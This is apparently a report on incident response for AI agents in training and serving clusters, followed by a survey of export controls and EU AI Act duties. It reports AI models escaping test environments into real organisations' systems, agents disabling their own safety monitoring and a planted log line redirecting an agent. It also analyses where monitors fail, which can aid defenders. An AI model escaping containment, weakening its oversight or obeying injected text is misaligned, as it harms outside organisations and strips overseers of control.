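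The agencies use the term "control incident" for a case in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules or security measures meant to define its task or keep it under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the people running the agent nor an attacker directed the action. The AI system causes a control incident, whereas a cyberattack targets a system or its information.

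In the case of job 4130, an attacker planted a false line in a log, and the agent then asked to requeue a healthy job. The agencies treat prompt injection as an instruction, so this was an attempted cyberattack. If the agent had made the same request with no planted text, the gateway's refusal might have made the event a near-miss instead of a control incident. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident.

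The same event can be a control incident for an agent's developer and a cybersecurity incident for another company, as when the agent breaks into that company's system unprompted. Other control incidents involve no hacking, such as an unauthorised payment or message to an outsider.

The first steps should be the same whether an attacker manipulated the agent or the agent acted without instruction, because the cause may be unknown in the first hour and can remain disputed, as Kiro's part in the AWS outage still is. The repair depends on the cause. After a prompt injection, the developer looks for the attacker and closes the route the injected text came in by. If the agent acted without instruction, there is no attacker to remove, and every other copy of the same model may do the same thing.

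### Scoring severity

The agencies ask companies to set clear indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses. They also list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now a developer has to write its own scale. The US government's existing scale for cyber incidents is a poor substitute. Its "Emergency" level requires an imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or people's lives, according to CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*. An agent that switched off its own logging and harmed nobody would probably rate low on that scale, but the developer should treat it as serious.

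The table below is a starting point for the example.

| Score | Example | First response | Who approves a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gateway stops an agent from interrupting a healthy job | Review the next working day | Infrastructure team |
| 2 | An agent exceeds its task, but staff can undo the result | Revoke the agent's credential | Head of security |
| 3 | An agent weakens monitoring, or someone tampers with a BMC | Isolate the affected machines | Named executive |
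| 4 | Weights leave the cluster, or an agent enters an outside organisation's systems | Stop the agents involved and cut outgoing links | Named executive, after an outside review |

### Who acts at each step

In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reported on a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. It lists the coordination of duties among model developers, deployers and users as work still to do. The developer therefore has to put its own division into both contracts:

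| Step | Developer | Training cloud | Serving cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Watches agents, Slurm and the gateways | Watches BMCs, firmware and the network | Watches the control plane and network |
| Preserve evidence | Saves agent transcripts, gateway logs and memory | Saves BMC and network logs, and keeps the server out of use | Saves control-plane and network logs |
| Contain | Revokes credentials and decryption keys, and stops jobs | Blocks the server's network ports | Blocks outgoing connections |
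| Recover | Chooses a clean checkpoint and approves the restart | Replaces the server | Supplies fresh servers for attestation |
| Report | Tells application builders, outside victims and government | Tells the developer and other affected tenants | Tells the developer and other affected tenants |

The developer's head of security should lead when the incident involves an agent or the weights, because only the developer can see what the agent was doing. If an intruder has reached several tenants, the cloud provider has to lead inside its own network. Each company should name a person who can be reached at any hour and has authority to act.

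### Detecting the incident

The agencies tell designers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. A misconfigured setting that no employee ever noticed can therefore become urgent to fix once agents run on the same system.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards of released versions, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt to hide what they had done.

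Because the safeguards had been deliberately turned off, the network barrier mattered more than usual, but it was missing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the first three incidents to a fault inside a third party's test environment. A developer should therefore try to reach the internet from inside every test environment before the agent starts, including any run by a supplier. That check wouldn't have prevented a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access. The agencies' advice to permit only listed addresses, through a monitored gateway, is more useful in that case.

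Finding such incidents afterwards is also hard. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search, in which AI agents checked 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the four known cases. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. Four cases are too few to establish a detection rate, but the miss shows that a single search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no incidents occurred. Johnson reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer.

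Chris Painter, president of METR, a research group that tests AI models, told Congress in October that developers now rely almost entirely on AI to monitor models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies caution against relying on AI alone. Also in October, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

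In the example, the monitors should run under the security team's account, which the agent can't access. The agencies also want companies to validate the monitors. The security team can do this by staging a harmless but forbidden action each week and checking that an alarm reaches a person. If no alarm arrives, the team should treat that as a possible incident.

#### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

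Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose the developer's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and the monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It would then raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and about ten correct ones.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
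- Share of alarms that are true: 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9 ≈ 1%

Reviewing about 1,010 alarms a day at three minutes each would take more than six people on eight-hour shifts, and they would find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100. Raising the catch rate to 100% would hardly help. To get as many true alarms as false ones, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If the first check raises about 1,000 false alarms and ten true ones, a second check that also catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms would leave about ten of each. But if the second check is a similar AI model that repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 500 false alarms would remain.

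The developer can also look at whole tasks instead of single actions. Suppose the million actions come from 50,000 tasks of 20 actions each. If false alarms occur independently, about 990 harmless tasks a day will have at least one, but only about nine will have two or more. Requiring two alarms in the same task would therefore remove nearly all the false ones, though the reduction will be smaller in practice because a harmless script that sets off a rule once tends to set it off again.

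The two-alarm rule also misses attacks that need only one action, such as deleting a checkpoint. Any detection rule would catch such an action too late, so the gateway has to block it before it runs.

### Preserving the evidence

In *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, Hale (2026) writes that the agencies' response stage begins with collecting evidence, followed by mitigation and shutdown. Taken literally, this order would leave a harmful agent running while staff copied files. It is better to collect evidence continuously, so that most of it already exists when someone stops the agent.

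Some evidence disappears quickly. Restarting a server clears its memory, and deleting a container removes its files. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, which means discarding a machine after one task. This makes it harder for an intruder to leave anything behind, but it also destroys evidence for investigators. The gateway already writes its logs to the security team's storage. The developer should also copy agent transcripts there as the agent works, and keep any suspect machine instead of discarding it.

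No single company can collect all the evidence. For incident 0412, it is split between the training cloud's BMC log and the developer's Slurm records. On the serving cluster, confidential mode prevents the operator from reading the virtual machine's memory, so only the developer can capture it in readable form. The developer has to include a capture tool in the approved software before an incident, because adding one afterwards would make the machine fail attestation.

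The training cloud and the developer also need to keep their clocks synchronized. If the cloud's clock runs five minutes ahead of the developer's, investigators may conclude that a job caused a firmware change that happened before it.

Investigators may need records from well outside the incident. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate its test incidents independently for an initial eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agencies also recommend working with independent auditors. Critics quoted by Johnson argue that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a small group of little-known research organisations, and ask why the companies don't use established incident-response firms. The objection is reasonable for the network side of an investigation, but reading an agent's transcripts to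 work out why it acted is a newer skill, so a serious incident may need both kinds of investigator.

### Containing the damage

Intruders can move faster than a normal approval process. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* cites one security firm's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. In the fastest quarter of another firm's cases, data theft began within 72 minutes. In December 2026, CISA urged faster containment of intrusions by AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

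The FBI advises deciding in advance which protections run automatically, who may act without waiting for approval, and which decisions stay with the person responsible for the service. The October practices similarly call for a written policy that matches responses to defined scenarios, software to enforce it, and ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. Saul (2026), who runs AWS's incident response team for customers, suggests starting with a single decision tree that covers what the company can isolate without breaking production and what would happen if it did nothing.

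#### When software should act alone

The alarm calculation gives about 100 false alarms for each true one, so an automatic response is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents in a real incident is more than about 100 times the harm caused by a false stop.

Revoking the operations agent's credential easily passes that test because failed jobs just wait for an engineer, but stopping a healthy training run usually doesn't. On a cluster like Upstage's, with 480 GPUs and a checkpoint every 2 hours and 13 minutes, a sudden stop can waste up to 1,064 GPU-hours. To justify the stop, the prevented harm would have to be worth about 107,000 GPU-hours, more than nine days of work by the whole cluster. Theft of an unreleased model could easily do that much harm, but an agent reading the wrong log wouldn't.

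If every alarm stopped the same training run, the run would stop about every 86 seconds and never make progress. An attacker who learned this could halt training just by setting off alarms.

The developer should therefore decide separately for each kind of alarm whether to respond automatically. Perhaps 1% of the alarms from a general monitor of agents' behaviour are real, while a check for unknown firmware on a BMC may be right far more often. If half of the firmware alarms are real, isolating the server automatically makes sense whenever it prevents more harm than it causes.

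| Measure | Cost of a false alarm | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke one agent's credential | Its work waits for a person | Software |
| Block one agent's outgoing connections | Its current task may fail | Software |
| Suspend a research agent's own job | The researcher loses some time | Software, after two alarms or one severe one |
| Isolate a training server | The whole job stops | Software for unknown firmware, otherwise the on-call security engineer |
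| Cut off the serving gateway | Customers lose the service | On-call security engineer |
| Stop all training | Every job loses work | Head of security or named executive |

The first rows start with mild measures, as AEGIS's graded responses do. When an alarm is less urgent, an engineer can save a checkpoint before stopping the job, so that only minutes of work are lost. That checkpoint may contain an intruder's changes, so staff have to label it as suspect and keep it out of the release process.

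#### Shutting down a shared service

OpenAI's response to a recent incident shows how broad containment can become. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The incident became known for the breach of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The main change to its research systems that OpenAI has described is the temporary shutdown of its training container service on 20 July.

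Turning off a shared service is quick and thorough, but it interrupts every job that depends on it. The decision is easier if a developer runs tests of risky models on a separate container service with separate credentials, because the developer can then stop the tests without interrupting training.

Containment that involves more than one company needs rehearsal. The FBI recommends choosing one essential service, testing two of its existing protections, and repeating an everyday task after each test to see whether the task still works. The developer could revoke the operations agent's credential one night and check that a failed job still reaches an engineer. It could then time how long the training cloud takes to isolate an idle server when asked outside office hours.

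### Recovering and restarting

The agencies want companies to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. After incident 0412, the developer and the training cloud would go through these steps:

1. **Replace the server.** The training cloud should supply another machine instead of relying on a firmware report from a BMC that may be compromised. The replacement has to pass the developer's own checks.
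2. **Issue new credentials.** The developer replaces every key and password that the server or the agent could have read.
3. **Look for leftovers.** Staff check for scheduled jobs, unknown accounts and copies of the weights. If an agent was involved, they also look for notes it could have left for other agents. The agencies single out channels for copying weights or running a model unmonitored.
4. **Choose a checkpoint.** The job resumes from the last one saved before the firmware changed at 01:40.
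5. **Test the repaired limit.** A tester repeats the forbidden action from the agent's position, and the system has to refuse it.

The fourth step wastes a lot of computing time if nobody knows when the tampering began. Going back two days on 480 GPUs discards about 23,000 GPU-hours. SANS, a security training organisation, asks companies whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their files, or could only say they had found no evidence of tampering. Signed hashes show that a checkpoint hasn't changed since the developer signed it, but not that the training job was sound when it saved the file. If the developer can't narrow down the date, it can restart from an old checkpoint and keep the later ones in isolation, in case investigators clear them.

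According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. Executives have the authority to accept an expensive delay, but they feel the most pressure to end it because the developer keeps paying rent on idle accelerators. The developer should therefore require the head of security to confirm in writing that the five steps are complete before a project restarts. The executive should be able to postpone a restart, but not to approve one while a step is incomplete.

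### Reporting it

The last three practices, all voluntary here, are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. Whether the law also requires a notice depends on the country and the kind of data.

A long delay before victims learn of a breach can leave them unable to protect themselves. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". During such a delay, the victim can't look for further damage, and its logs may expire. For example, a portal that kept logs for 60 days would have lost its June records before anyone knew to save them.

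Slow detection and slow notice can both cause such a delay, so the developer should record when each incident happened, when staff found credible evidence of it and when they told each affected party. A reasonable internal target would be a deadline of 24 hours from finding the evidence to telling each party, or less where the law or a contract requires it. CoreWeave's standard terms set no such deadline, so the developer should ask both clouds for one.

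The first notice doesn't need a full explanation. US federal agencies that report an incident to CISA don't have to identify the attacker or estimate the potential impact, because CISA's staff assess both. Anthropic published its July account as its current understanding, promised to update it and added the fourth case in September. In a first notice, the developer could give the time, the systems affected, the measures taken so far and a person to call. It should also ask the other party to preserve its logs.

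The agencies also recommend a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. If an agent on the training cluster attacks another company, that company will probably see the training cloud's network addresses and complain to the cloud provider. The provider's abuse desk therefore needs the name of the developer's incident lead. The developer could also be the victim of someone else's test. SANS advises organisations to plan for a supplier's internal test breaching their systems, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers.

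Sharing information about an incident more widely can wait until the immediate danger is over. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes a formal incident report, which goes to a designated government body, from the continuing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. Near-misses are well suited to the continuing exchange. For example, a developer that finds a supplier's test environment open to the internet can warn the supplier's other customers before any of their agents escapes.

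## Meeting government requirements across providers and countries

The developer must comply with export controls and the EU AI Act, whereas the incident practices from NIST and its partner agencies are voluntary. Each of these laws sets a governance boundary, a limit beyond which a company, team or agent may not act without another party's authority. Some also apply to companies with no office in the jurisdiction that enacted them.

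The table shows which measures were binding in early December 2026.

| Measure | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on remote access to AI chips | Binding | In force since 19 November 2026; comments open until 19 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Binding | Applied from 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Binding later | From December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
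| Malaysian advisory to data centres | Advice | In preparation in November 2026 |
| US incident practices | Voluntary | Published on 16 October 2026 |
| US framework for access to models before release | Voluntary in form | Ordered in June 2026 |
| Congressional bills on frontier AI | Proposal | None passed |
| Critical infrastructure designation for AI | Proposal | Published in August 2026 |

### The US rule on rented computing

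Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced US chip could often rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud. It repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips.

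Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the US rule on remote access to GPUs. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to supply "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule applies if the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It still covers US chips that are built into foreign-made servers.

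"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At NVIDIA's published speeds, a B200 GPU has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 333 of them reach the limit. A cluster like Upstage's, with 480 training GPUs, would exceed the limit, with a TPP of about 17 million.

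Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading customers over several sites if those sites share resources and balance work as one system. Two linked data centres that each rent 200 B200s to Chinese companies would together supply about 14.4 million units. It is less clear whether an operator must add up the computing power it supplies to different customers. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as covering power supplied to "companies", while Wiley refers to "an entity". Until BIS settles the point, a careful operator should count all such customers together.

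Data centres that already have their chips are covered too. A change of use can require a licence, even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original sale. For example, if a Chinese company bought the developer halfway through its lease, the training cloud could need a licence. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS makes contestable claims about whether some earlier deals of this kind were legal, so operators should review old contracts as well as new ones.

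The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with US headquarters are exempt if monthly reports are filed. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the limit on remote computing.

### What an operator must find out about its customers

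The rule calls for "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). An operator therefore needs to establish four things:

1. **Who ultimately owns the tenant.** A subsidiary's local address is not enough. In BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the bureau had already clarified in May that sales of chips to a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company need a licence.
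2. **Who will use the computing power.** A tenant may be renting for someone else.
3. **How much power each tenant can reach**, counted across linked sites.
4. **What has changed since the tenant signed**, including its owner, its own customers and the size of its lease.

The end user of the chips is the hardest detail to check. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that a company called Speedmatrix ran NVIDIA chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. In an arrangement like that, an operator that checks only its direct customer may never learn who is using the chips.

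An operator can't protect itself from US export regulations by not asking questions. The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids learning the facts.

A separate US rule from January 2026, on licences to ship chips to China, suggests what evidence officials may want. The Federal Register text requires applicants to list remote users who are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in any of eight places, including China and Russia. The recipient of the chips must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. An operator that keeps such a list from the start will find a later licence application much easier.

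### The conflict with confidential computing

Confidential computing prevents an operator from reading a tenant's memory, but the operator still knows who signed the contract and how many accelerators the tenant has rented. Most of the rule depends on facts like these.

The conflict is sharper where the law depends on what the chips are used for. A Chinese shopping company could rent 1,000 GPUs for product recommendations, which are exempt, and then use them to train a language model. In confidential mode, the operator couldn't detect this by inspecting the job or reading the GPUs' performance counters. Confidential mode also makes it harder to detect a tenant that secretly passes its machines to another company.

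Attestation could help if the tenant agreed to share its reports with the operator. An outside auditor would examine the recommendation software and publish its hash, and the operator would check that the servers had started that version. But the same general training software can often train either kind of model, so the auditor would also have to lock the settings and limit what the tenant could load afterwards. To qualify for the rule's exemption, the tenant would have to give up much of its freedom to change its code.

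Operators can respond by requiring tenants to name anyone they resell computing power to, and by reserving extra checks for large tenants that rely on the exemption. The example's training cloud, which rents out bare metal, already depends on this kind of disclosure. Operators shouldn't ban confidential mode, because that would expose every tenant's weights to the operators' staff.

### Should compute providers police their customers?

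The November rule gives operators part of the role that Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed for compute providers in AI regulation generally in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They argue that frontier models need so much computing power that a small number of providers can act as intermediaries between governments and developers. Banks already play a similar role when they check customers and keep records to prevent money laundering, as do airlines when they check passengers' identities.

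The paper gives providers four roles:

- **Securing systems.** Providers protect models, data and the infrastructure itself.
- **Keeping records.** They record who used how much computing power, which also helps investigators after an incident.
- **Verifying.** They confirm customers' identities and some facts about large jobs.
- **Enforcing.** They restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

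Heim and colleagues think this is feasible because providers already collect much of the information for billing and maintenance. The first two columns below follow their analysis, and the third applies it to a server in confidential mode.

| Question | What a provider can normally tell | In confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Identity, from account and company records | No change |
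| How much computing power did it use? | Yes, from billing and hardware data | No change |
| Is the job training or serving? | Probably, from patterns of hardware use | Fewer signals |
| What data did the model train on? | No, without access to the customer's code and data | The customer might one day be able to prove it without revealing the data |
| Did the developer run a required safety test? | No, without the same access | The same |

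The provider is therefore well placed to notice a large training run, but not to judge whether the resulting model is dangerous. Even the simpler classification could fail if a customer tries to disguise a job. Heim and colleagues list resistance to such evasion as an unsolved problem.

Privacy is another objection. Records of computing use can reveal when a developer is training a new model and roughly how large the run is, even though they don't contain the model's weights. Heim and colleagues want providers to keep only high-level information. That limits the loss of privacy, but a list of every large training run in a country would still attract spies and competitors.

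The proposal would also give more power to already powerful companies. Google rents TPUs to developers whose models compete with its own. If it had to verify and enforce the rules, it would learn about its rivals' plans and could stop their work. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited, because the duties would cover only providers of large-scale AI computing and customers running jobs that cost tens of millions of dollars or more. But those customers are the most likely to compete with their provider. Heim and colleagues also want the rules to cover a company's use of its own data centres, which raises the question of who would check a provider's reports about itself.

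Developers could also move to countries with looser rules, so the paper describes international adoption as essential. Even one country's rules can be unstable. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the US order the paper uses as a case study.

The case for requiring providers to keep records and verify customers' identities is much stronger than the case for requiring them to enforce rules. A mistaken record can be corrected, but a provider that wrongly cuts off a customer may ruin a training run or take down a service that thousands of people use. A government that wants providers to enforce its rules should therefore decide itself which customer or job to stop, give the provider exact instructions, and give the customer a quick way to appeal.

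### The EU's cybersecurity duties

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents. A model provider that rents all its machines still has the cybersecurity duty, so it must get the necessary protections from its cloud companies by contract.

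The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A cluster of 480 B200s running for 55 days at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed would perform about 2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of that threshold. The developer in the example may therefore stay below the threshold with its first model and cross it with a later one. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

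The word "adequate" is vague, but signatories to the voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, are expected to define which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. Protection against those attackers is close to RAND's SL3, the minimum already set for both clouds in the example.

These duties, which became enforceable on 2 August 2026, include measures against cybersecurity risks and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover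 or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The duties also apply to providers outside the EU that supply the European market. Companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission if they think its provider has neglected cybersecurity.

The Commission has started to use these powers. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity as well as safety and copyright. The office began questioning OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other companies' systems.

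Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in those cases, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still describing questions from the Commission, so it is not yet clear what level of security the Commission will accept as adequate. A developer can best prepare by keeping the evidence it would need to answer such questions, including its choice of attackers, its duty table and the results of its isolation tests.

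### Letting government evaluators in

The United States has a looser counterpart to the EU's power to evaluate models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice, partly because the Commerce Department had used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

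Some members of Congress want to go further with the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It was not law as of 4 December, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Any of these arrangements would add another group of insiders to the threat analysis. An evaluator needs to query an unreleased model, perhaps with its safeguards off, but seldom needs a copy of the weights. The developer can provide access through an environment separate from the public serving cluster, with its own gateway, named accounts and full logging. Evaluators working on site should follow the same two-person and escort rules as staff. The developer should agree in advance on who may read the logs, since they would reveal which dangerous abilities the government was testing for.

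### The proposal to designate AI as critical infrastructure

A different proposal would give operators more help from the US government. In August 2026, the non-profit group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for AI to become the country's 17th critical infrastructure sector. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) reports that the new sector would cover leading models and their weights, data centres, chips and the platforms that serve models. CISA would lead the sector's defence against cyberattacks.

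The group argues that an attack on a few widely used models could disrupt several other sectors at once. Designation would give companies access to federal services, often free, such as incident response, security software and live threat intelligence. It would also make AI companies a higher priority when agencies divide limited resources, which could especially help against physical attacks, since Iranian drones have already struck Amazon data centres.

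Matt Hayden, a former US homeland security official, expects leading models to be covered eventually, either in a new sector or within an existing one such as information technology. He also predicts that agencies will fight over which of them leads. The space and cloud industries have also asked to be designated. A developer shouldn't count on this help when it plans its security. The services CyberScoop lists would not replace a cloud provider's duty to isolate its tenants.

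### Which rules reach each party in the example

Suppose the developer is headquartered in the United States, the training cloud is a Malaysian company with a data centre in Johor, and the serving cloud is a German company with its machines in Germany. Both clouds use chips covered by US export controls.

| Party | Binding rules | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training cloud, Malaysia | US export rule | Check customers' ownership and count their computing power; make sure its suppliers have licences for new chips |
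| Serving cloud, Germany | US export rule | Make the same customer checks |
| Developer, United States | EU AI Act, because it sells to European customers; US export rule if it transfers chips | Meet the model duties that apply to its size of model; tell both clouds who owns it and who uses the machines |
| Application builder, EU | EU AI Act | Tell users that they are talking to an AI; prepare for the high-risk rules if its product falls under them |
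| End user | None of these | Has the right to complain to the AI Office about suspected violations |

The training cloud shouldn't assume that a US tenant exempts it from the Malaysian licence requirement. The exemption is for US-headquartered recipients or end users of the chips, and BIS may not treat a tenant as either. A licence delay could leave the developer without replacement servers, so the developer should ask how many spares are already in the country.

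The US rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" a company, but it is unclear whether that includes answers from a model that the developer runs. The developer should therefore record where each large application builder that uses its models has its headquarters, and get legal advice before dedicating hundreds of accelerators to a Chinese-owned one.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an export category for certain model weights, which could have complicated copying the developer's weights from Malaysia to Germany. BIS never enforced the rule, and the November rule removes the category. The developer still has to check general export controls, sanctions, and rules on any personal data copied with the weights.

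Both contracts should require each side to report a change of ownership before it takes effect, and to say which other countries' authorities can demand records or access. The operations agent also needs a legal limit on where it can move jobs. If the training cloud runs short of spare servers in Johor and offers some in another country, the gateway should block the move until the developer's lawyers have added that site to the approved list.
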